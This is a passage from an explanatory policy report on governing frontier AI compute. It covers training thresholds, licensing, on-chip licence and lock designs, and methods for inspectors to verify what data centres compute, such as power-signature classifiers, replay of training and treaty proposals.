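Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field advances and take other measures of risk into account. A threshold defined relative to the largest existing models would cover a fairly steady number of developers, so it suits laws meant to monitor the leading ones. A fixed threshold suits laws concerned with a specific danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one.

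### Unverified figures and legal objections

All these systems depend on figures that developers report. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported training runs. Methods for doing so exist mainly in research, although cloud providers could already use their billing records to check whether a customer's figure is plausible.

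Self-reporting is least reliable near the threshold. A developer that used 1.1 x 10^25 operations and reported 9.5 x 10^24 would be within the EU's margin of error, and nobody could prove bad faith. One that used 5 x 10^26 would have to understate its compute more than fiftyfold to escape the same duties. It would also have to explain how it had used 100,000 chips for five months, and its own engineers could expose it. False reports are therefore a bigger problem for covering middling models than frontier ones. Some American legislators also want outside checks. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, defines a class of independent verification organisations.

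Companies may also challenge the duties in court. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence, and critics doubted that it could authorise routine reporting requirements for software. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order. A statute would avoid that weakness, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines on counting compute are not binding, so a developer near the threshold could ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the law differently.

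Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect privacy to be another obstacle. They ask who would check companies' claims, how the checkers would protect trade secrets, and whether government access to such information would violate privacy or property rights. They compare the problem to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI open a suspect's iPhone, a dispute that ended without a ruling on whether the government could compel the company. They propose collecting very little, for example whether a run has passed the threshold but not the data used in it. A compute threshold suits this approach because an accurate total reveals little about how a model works. A licence requires much more disclosure, since officials need to examine a model before approving it.

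### Who gains from a licence

Licences may protect the companies that already have them. Much of the cost of an application is the same for a large model as for a small one, so it weighs more on a small developer. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for rented H100s, and 40% utilisation, the burden of a hypothetical $5 million in testing and legal work would be:

| Training compute | Cost of chip time | $5 million as a share |
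|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $14 million | 36% |
| 10^26 | $139 million | 3.6% |
| 5 x 10^26 | $694 million | 0.7% |

A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts nearly every developer for whom the cost of compliance would be decisive. A threshold of 10^25 would exempt fewer of them, because many start-ups could raise the $14 million needed to train a model at that scale. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would further favour established companies if they could keep selling their existing models while new competitors could not train any.

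Legislators have tried to spare small companies with a second test. SB 1047 would have covered new models only if their training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. But if the price of an H100 fell below about $1.44 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, and the law would no longer cover the model. SB 53 instead reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. That test is more stable, although a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a frontier model and avoid those duties.

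Foreign governments have a similar complaint about American rules. According to Bernabei and colleagues, France's AI commission said that Biden's order helped reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. The complaint applied more to checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies than to the reporting duty for American developers. A licence that only American companies could realistically obtain would make the complaint much stronger.

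Licensing also gives power to whoever issues the licences. A president who could decide which companies may train frontier models could reward allies, punish critics or demand money. The Trump administration's handling of Nvidia's H20 sales to China shows that this worry is realistic. The Sanders-Casar bill would give its new department a board of experts, but the board would only advise. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would limit the danger more than an advisory board, but they would also make it harder to refuse a licence on incomplete evidence.

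Supporters of licensing reply that power is already concentrated. A few companies can afford frontier training, and their executives decide what to build and when to release it. Sanders says that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" should not write their own rules. A licence would make the companies answer to an elected government, though it would not reduce the number of people who control frontier AI. Whether licensing is an improvement depends largely on how well courts and legislators can restrain the licensing authority.

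## Meters and licences built into the chip

A compute threshold depends on figures that developers report, and refusing someone a licence doesn't disable chips they already own. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are controls built into the chip itself. A chip could keep a secure record of its own operations, or run only while it held a current licence from a regulator. Chips on sale already contain some of the parts needed, because cloud customers want secure hardware. But as of April 2026, nobody had manufactured either of the main designs meant to stop owners from bypassing these controls.

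### What a chip could be made to do

An H100 already has performance counters that record its operations, memory traffic, link traffic and power use, according to RAND research that Ansari cites. The counters were designed for debugging. One chip's count is little use for checking whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.3 x 10^22 operations a year, so training a model with 10^26 operations takes nearly 8,000 chip-years. A regulator would have to add up the counts from every chip used to train the model, without counting any work twice.

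A chip can also prove what software it started with, which engineers call attestation. When an H100 starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, the built-in software that manages the chip. It can then use its secret key to sign a report on its identity and firmware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software provides this kind of signed proof, which also confirms that the hardware's configuration is intact, according to TecnoAndroid. Proving which training program ran on a whole cluster is much harder. Ansari notes that Nvidia's protected computing mode did not yet cover jobs spread over many accelerators.

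Another option is to limit how many chips can work together. Each chip would have fast links only to an approved group. One proposal that came out of a BIS request for comment would hold all other traffic below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that the H100's fast links carry. If that limit applied to each chip, and each group had 64 chips that split the two terabytes of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, the groups would need at least half a minute to exchange corrections at every step. Ansari found no study of what limit would stop frontier training without hindering scientific computing, and training methods that communicate less often would make any limit less effective.

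The most forceful option is a chip that stops working when its licence runs out.

### One licence from application to renewal

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version of this idea. It is known as offline licensing because the chip never has to be connected to the regulator. The licence is a small file that states which chip it is for, its own number and how many clock cycles it allows. Clock cycles are the ticks that time a chip's work, so they measure running time rather than operations. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second:

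10^15 / (1.8 x 10^9) = 556,000 seconds, or about 6.4 days.

The licence then goes through these steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with its private key and returns the file.
2. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware and looks for an unused licence in its memory.
3. It checks the regulator's signature, its own identity number and the licence number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
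4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the 10^15 cycles to its allowance.
5. The allowance counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for the next licence, and without one it does no more computing.

The regulator can disable chips by refusing to renew their licences. If inspectors find that 500 chips have disappeared from a data centre, the regulator stops issuing licences for them, and the chips stop working within about a week even if nobody knows where they are. An owner could prepare for this by hoarding licences, so the regulator can ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

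Keeping a permanent record of used licences is difficult on existing chips, which Petrie thinks may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of memory that nobody can reset. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept only 100 licences in its lifetime. To cover five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days, so a thief could use a stolen chip for up to 18 days. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence, so every restart uses up another bit. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to create a random number and accept only a licence signed for that number, so that it needs no record of old licences.

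In a scheme that RAND describes, the chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed rather than stop completely. According to Ansari, RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts a processor's features.

### Three ways to build it

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on, and each controls something simple but necessary, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. If a block has no valid licence, its part of the chip stops and the overall computation goes wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. A block needs about 40,000 transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up very little of the chip:

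10,000 x 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors barely enough for blocks that include protection against physical attacks. Even at twice the size, the blocks would occupy only 1% of the chip, so area is unlikely to be the obstacle. A more serious weakness is that identical blocks share any design flaw. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. Another weakness is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective shell.

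*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design called FlexHEG, in which a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and handles all data entering or leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" can record the chip's work, encrypt its output or block a job that breaks the rules. It can also combine signed records from many chips into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys, and it can also be set to destroy the chip.

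FlexHEG's rules are software, so they can change. The processor could require an update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived. The overhead is harder to judge than for the security blocks. A separate processor takes little or no area on the AI chip, but the enclosure adds hardware, and Ansari finds no published estimate of how much the design would slow the chip. The design depends entirely on one processor and its enclosure.

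An early version could use processors that data centres already have. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers network cards such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8, which is programmable, has built-in encryption and handles 100 gigabytes per second. Amazon already uses its own cards to isolate cloud customers from one another. But a network card mainly handles traffic between servers. Nvidia's B200s exchange data within a cabinet over separate links at up to 1,800 gigabytes per second, and most of that data would bypass the card.

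The cheapest design uses the chip's existing performance counters and adds logic that stops the chip at a licensed maximum. Ansari rates it the weakest against a determined owner, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were not designed to resist tampering. It might be good enough for domestic rules, where large cloud companies have reasons to cooperate.

| Design | Extra area on the AI chip | Main weakness | Maturity in April 2026 |
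|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | About 0.5% for 10,000 blocks | Shared design flaws, no protective shell | Detailed design, never manufactured |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Little or none, but a separate processor and enclosure | Everything depends on one processor | Outline design, never manufactured |
| Existing counters | Almost none | Accessible through firmware | Counters in use, licensing logic missing |

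### Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms

Ansari searched the policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor the use of compute, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Each received one or more of four grades:

- **Currently deployable:** a working prototype or product exists.
- **Near-term:** it needs engineering but no basic research.
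- **Requires R&D:** it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** nobody has a clear way to build it.

When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade. The grades are one researcher's reading of public documents, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private.

Ansari then compared the mechanisms with what different kinds of regulation need. A national regulator can do a lot with billing records, customer checks and the power to cut off cloud accounts, which are all deployable or close to it. Rivals who sign a treaty need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting each other. Several of the mechanisms best suited to providing it, including on-chip metering, FlexHEG and off-switches, still require research and development. Requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically is speculative. A treaty would not have to wait for every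 new chip function, though, because inspectors can already visit data centres and governments can already restrict chipmaking tools.

Simpler functions already work on real hardware, including Nvidia's signed reports and the location checks that researchers demonstrated on H100s. These show that a chip can identify itself to an outsider, but not that it can enforce a limit against its owner.

### Chips already sold

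Ansari reports an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If development began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari roughly guesses that control over advanced chipmaking could erode between 2032 and 2036, which leaves little room for delay.

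No one can add security blocks to a finished chip, but older chips' share of total compute shrinks quickly while the industry grows. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has a lock, unlocked chips will make up 1 / 2.5^4, or about 2.6%, of the total after four years. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 would still be enough for 200 clusters like the one in the example run. Regulators could therefore use hardware locks to govern frontier training in the 2030s, but there would still be plenty of unlocked machines able to repeat the training runs of 2025.

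Firmware updates could add licensing to some of these chips sooner. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months, that a sturdier version would take six months, and that existing chips could support licensing within a year. The H100 appears to have the security features this needs, including a way to block a return to older firmware. Nvidia set a precedent in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards. Petrie thinks a licence check would be simpler than the mining limit because it doesn't have to recognise what the chip is doing. But Nvidia accidentally released test software that removed the mining limit, and a licence check could fail in a similar way.

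Someone also has to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require installation by law or make it a condition of easier export licences, and that a manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives might persuade a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but not the owner of a smuggled one.

### Foster's licence to operate

Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, is Congress's main advocate of operating licences. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he was planning a bill requiring regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, would let officials find diverted chips but not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

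In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. According to Newsroom America, anyone operating advanced chips would need a licence, which each chip would have to verify before it could connect. It is unclear from published accounts who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether they would apply to chips in the United States. A single check at start-up would not stop a chip that stayed switched on after its licence expired, so the bill would also need some kind of countdown.

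According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, a start-up lock would be much harder to build than a location check. That is compatible with Petrie's short schedule, because a firmware lock that stops an ordinary reseller is much easier to build than one that stops a well-equipped smuggler. Foster's bill would have to specify which kind of lock it requires.

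### Back doors and kill switches

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, meaning hidden ways to get past the owner's controls. The United States had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors.

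In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit any built-in switch. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private messages and proved to have security flaws. Jon Martindale, writing for Tom's Hardware in 2026, argued that a legal requirement to include tracking hardware could cost Nvidia further sales, since China was already so wary when it merely suspected such hardware.

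Reber's security argument applies best to a switch that someone can operate remotely. An offline licence has no "off" command for a hacker to send, and licences that last for days give owners time to get new ones by another route if the network fails. But if an attacker destroyed every copy of the regulator's private key, all the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and in the security-block design the matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it in chips already made. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. A regulator can still shut chips down by withholding renewals, so "kill switch" is a fair description of the effect.

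Ordinary design flaws are also likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that researchers found many vulnerabilities in SGX, a system for protected computing that Intel introduced in 2015. It adds that better security can delay the whole AI chip, which chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to avoid. Ansari replies that an imperfect lock is enough if breaking it costs companies and smugglers more than complying, and if a government that breaks it leaves evidence inspectors can find.

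Petrie wants the security blocks to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, so meeting that goal would mean making the cost of unlocking one higher still. That is nearly three times the price of a chip plus its share of the other equipment at Colossus. Chinese buyers already pay well above the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, so a lock that added a few thousand dollars would deter few of them. Nobody will know how much protection these designs give until someone manufactures them and tries to break them.

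### Who controls the licences

A working lock gives whoever controls it a lot of power. The United States could threaten to shut down a country's data centres during a trade dispute, and a bank or hospital that depended on them would have only days to find a replacement. After the US reversals on H20 chip exports in 2025, foreign buyers have reason to worry about relying on Washington to renew their licences.

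The usual remedy is to divide the power among several parties. Petrie's 2024 design allows licences to require signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group. The FlexHEG proposal would let several major states approve every rule, and it includes a version that only verifies claims and cannot block anything. The proposal concedes that a worldwide system to control compute use would have "significant potential for abuse", but argues that governments alarmed enough to want one would impose some form of oversight anyway.

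Shared control is better suited to a treaty than to export enforcement, because the United States would want to cut off a smuggled chip without asking other governments. The more freely it can do that, the less other countries will trust the chips. Even under a shared system, a state that can make its own chips could go back to producing unlocked ones.

Importing countries could also buy from another supplier, though they have few alternatives at present because Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Nvidia has few sales of data-centre chips left to lose in China. It said in August 2026 that its revenue from them there was close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The commercial risk is greater in countries that buy freely from Nvidia today. A licence could attract some customers if it gave them access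 to chips they could not otherwise buy under export rules, as Petrie suggests, but buyers who already have access would gain nothing from it.

The long wait for hardware locks makes this problem worse. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output could grow more than tenfold by 2030, at least two years before locked chips are likely to be widespread. A firmware lock could arrive while buyers still have few alternatives to Nvidia, but it would be easier to break than a hardware lock.

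## Verifying what a data centre is computing

Chips that can meter or lock themselves are unlikely to be widespread before the 2030s. Until then, verifying what a data centre computes will depend on the operator's records and outside checks. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, used as its test case an agreement between the United States and China that would require developers to declare every training run above 10^26 operations before it starts. Under such an agreement, an inspector would have to confirm that the declared runs went as described and that nobody secretly carried out another run above the threshold, which is much harder.

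The inspector has to find the sites, count their chips, establish what the chips ran and look for chips that the operator did not declare. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheat will choose the step where detection is least likely. Thorough checks at one step therefore cannot make up for weak checks at another.

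### Finding the sites

The threshold determines how small a site the inspector has to find. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^26 operations in less than ten months:

10^26 / (10,000 x 10^15 x 0.4) = 2.5 x 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, that many chips draw about 10 MW. Epoch AI normally starts tracking sites at ten times that size. The survey cites an estimate, with 70% confidence, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so an inspector would start without knowing the number of sites to within a factor of four. The range is probably too low, because it misses some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use.

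The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends doing the same for data centres and describes infrared images as particularly promising. Even an operator who hides the chillers must release the heat somewhere. But an infrared image cannot show what produced the heat, so a search would also find factories and data centres that do no AI work.

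Power records can help to identify possible data centres. An electricity company knows which customers draw a large, steady load day and night, and these may include buildings that look ordinary from above. This works less well for small sites, because large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power continuously. There are also many sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

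A government trying to hide a site could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. Sensors can detect the ground vibration and noise from an underground site's cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* treats them as a way to confirm a suspicion, since they are no use for searching a whole country.

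### Counting the chips

Inspectors can compare a sample of the chips on site with delivery records, as they would to detect smuggling. A complete registry of advanced chips and their owners would help them do this better, but a registry opened in 2027 would have to begin by recording more than 20 million H100-equivalents already in use.

A chip count sets an upper limit on how much computation a site can have done. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so an inspector can ignore a site of that size unless it works together with others. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete twelve such runs in a year, but an inspector could not tell from the count alone whether it had.

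Small gaps in a national registry are a problem too. China had nearly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a registry covered 99% of them, the missing 19,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. A registry good enough for tax or customs purposes would be too incomplete for this rule, and inspectors would need other ways to look for the missing chips.

### Telling training from other work

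The operator's logs list the jobs that ran, but a dishonest operator can falsify them. One way to check the logs is workload classification, which infers the kind of job from outside signals and needs no access to the model or its data.

Training and inference produce different patterns of power use. When a chip updates a model's parameters during training, its power draw dips briefly because the update depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Inference only runs the finished model, without updating its parameters.

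Ansari reports that earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but the data included no attempts at concealment. In April 2026, Ansari noted that such classifiers had not been systematically tested against deception, though several researchers have done so since.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, and the classifier reached 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. To simulate an inspector facing a new disguise, they tested the classifier on each family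 after training it on the others. Detection averaged about 92%, but it fell below 90% for five families and to 43% in the hardest case.

When few jobs are training runs, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Across disguised and undisguised jobs, the classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other jobs. If a data centre ran 1,000 jobs and 10 of them were training runs, an inspector would get about 10 correct alarms and 30 false ones. Raising the threshold for flagging a job would reduce the false alarms, but the classifier would miss more training runs.

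These readings also pass through software on the monitored machine. A cloud company can trust them when checking on a customer, because the customer doesn't control that software. But the cloud company does, so a foreign inspector checking on the company can't trust the readings unless the chip itself protects them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 to avoid relying on the operator's software. Their classifier used five seconds of recording to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models absent from its training data. They then disguised training in four ways. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested still detected at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% for the fourth,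 depending on the AI model.

An extra rule that looked for the parameter update raised that figure to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the classifier would work against a new disguise. But the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

A classifier of this kind depends on examples of training, so it may miss training that an operator has disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an approach that needs no such examples. The operator declares what a chip will run, the inspector records the current while the chip runs it, and a program then flags any later reading that looks different.

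Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electrical current drawn by one H200 chip. A program analysing the current flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the program's alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which gives inspectors a reason to ask questions and may have an innocent explanation.

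The method's weak point is its reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. Tampering is more dangerous, because an operator who corrupts the recordings can make the program miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors therefore have to control the recording sessions, and they should regularly test the program with training they run themselves. They also need recordings from several days, because with a short reference from a single day, the program flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

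One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a frontier run needs thousands of chips to work in sync. Kimpson's experiment did not test this. It used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than the trillion-parameter example.

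### One meter for a whole site

A meter on a site's main supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange corrections, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls together. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since estimated one by simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

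Their program tracks the rhythm of training steps even when that rhythm drifts. With only two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, and the strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. With a full day of data, the program still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If inspectors ran the one-day test continuously at 100 honest sites, they would have to investigate about one false alarm every ten days.

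In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If the increase were the same at full scale, the 145-day example run would take between 280 and 530 days on the same chips.

These results are promising but come from simulated power data, in which the suspected job accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. A run that used a tenth of a large campus would produce a much weaker signal. Other machines that work in regular cycles can also cause false alarms, so the method needs a trial at a real data centre before anyone relies on it.

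### Replaying part of a run

Classification identifies the kind of job but not its size. For a declared run, the inspector can check the size by repeating some of the work, an approach Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and keeps the training program and data. The inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and compares the result with the snapshot at the end. If the developer invented that part of the record, the two should not match.

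Suppose the developer of the 145-day run saved a snapshot every hour and falsified 5% of the 3,480 intervals. Checking 59 intervals at random would expose the fraud 95% of the time (1 - 0.95^59). But each check repeats an hour's work by 100,000 chips, so an inspector with 1,000 chips would need about eight months to do all 59. Saving snapshots every five minutes would cut this to about 20 days, but the developer would have to store twelve times as much data, about 84,000 terabytes for the parameters alone.

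A replay seldom gives exactly the same numbers, because chips round their results and may add them up in a different order. The inspector has to allow small differences, and a cheat might exploit that allowance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists unsolved problems, including how to test for programs and data designed to pass a partial replay.

A successful replay shows that the declared work took place, but the same chips may have done other work as well. Since every operation uses energy, the electricity bill limits how much:

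hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) / least energy per hidden operation

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on Nvidia A100s and found that power draw alone is a weak constraint. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. They also found a practical way to hide at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. If inspectors can repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and impose further restrictions, the worst-case figure falls to 0.059.

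That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a very large cluster is still a lot of compute. For 100,000 H100s over a year, it comes to:

0.059 x 100,000 x 10^15 x 3.15 x 10^7 = 1.9 x 10^26 operations.

This is nearly twice the threshold. The calculation applies one chip's worst-case figure to a different chip, so the real gap may be smaller. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same margin would take more than five years to add up to a prohibited run. Power accounting therefore works best at medium-sized sites, and the largest ones need additional checks.

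### Watching the network

A secret training run is of limited use if its owner can't get the model out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures the traffic on every link between a data centre and the outside world. In the trillion-parameter example, the parameters take up two terabytes. A site that serves a chatbot sends its customers mostly text, so a transfer that large ought to stand out.

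The device does not detect training, and it can't stop an operator from using the model inside the building. It also depends on other measures to find secret transmitters and stop people from carrying storage drives out. Additional devices on the links between chips would capture the numbers the chips exchange. These numbers are much better evidence of what the chips are computing, but they are also among the developer's most valuable secrets.

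### Looking for chips left out

All these checks apply only to chips the inspector knows about. Others may be in an undeclared building, or in a part of a declared data centre that is said to contain none. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests borrowing "undeclared item inspections" from arms control, in which inspectors visit places where the operator says there is nothing to find. It also recommends checking buildings against their plans, looking for undeclared construction by satellite and monitoring purchases of data centre equipment. An operator who smuggles in 10,000 chips still has to buy transformers and cooling plant for them.

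Evidence can also come from people, which requires little new technology. A large secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. If 200 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87% (1 - 0.99^200). But colleagues influence one another, and a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the true figure could be much lower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes ready to use but finds their effectiveness unclear, for much the same reason.

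### Keeping secrets during a check

Developers will resist inspections that expose their models, training methods or customers' data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes several ways to limit what an inspector learns. One is confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data private while the chip processes it. The developer supplies a model, the inspector supplies a test, and both review the program that combines them. Both see the result, but neither sees what the other supplied. The board warns that confidential computing probably won't stop every attack by a state.

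Two governments could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. A developer could bring snapshots there for replay, and the inspectors would see only whether they matched. Neither side would have to trust the other's building, but both would still have to trust the chips in the shared one. For existing data centres, the board suggests sealed meters that record power and communication patterns. These meters cannot directly reveal the content of a calculation, which protects secrets but limits what inspectors can prove with them.

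Experts the board consulted disagreed widely about how feasible it is to build verification into the hardware. The most optimistic thought governments could have such hardware in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

### What a treaty would limit

Proposals for international agreements differ in what they restrict, and this determines how much inspectors have to see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would control access to chips and is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The agreement would begin by giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique identity number, recorded in a registry. In its fourth and last phase, it would support inspections by an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. National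 laws would separately require risk assessments before frontier training runs.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's main threshold and below the roughly 4 x 10^24 operations used for DeepSeek-R1. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

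To enforce these limits, MIRI's draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip rule therefore supports the ban fairly well, but someone with 16 chips could ignore the approval requirement without much risk of detection. Thermal images and power records would do little to help find so few chips, so inspectors would depend heavily on the registry and on informants.

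Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for verifying whatever rules governments agree on, without proposing particular limits themselves. The layers are security features in the chips, network monitors, power and other physical sensors combined with replay, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They identified more than 20 methods and interviewed 18 experts. Their system covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation perform about 1.6 x 10^25 operations, more than a thousand times MIRI's lower threshold.

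| Design | What it restricts | Size covered | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Access to advanced chips | Every state-of-the-art chip | A registry, later supporting an international agency |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training and research that could lead to superintelligence | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24, monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | A technical body under a US-Chinese council, and both countries' own agencies |
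| Baker and colleagues' six layers | Whatever rules governments agree on | Thousands of chips for months | A government body or a third party |

Inspectors could apply Baker and colleagues' system without entering small companies or university laboratories. The personnel-based layers could start soon, but the researchers expect that cheats could get round the technical ones until research has made substantial progress. MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and because better methods will make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but such low limits would require inspectors to monitor thousands of ordinary users of AI chips.

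### Does better checking expose more secrets?

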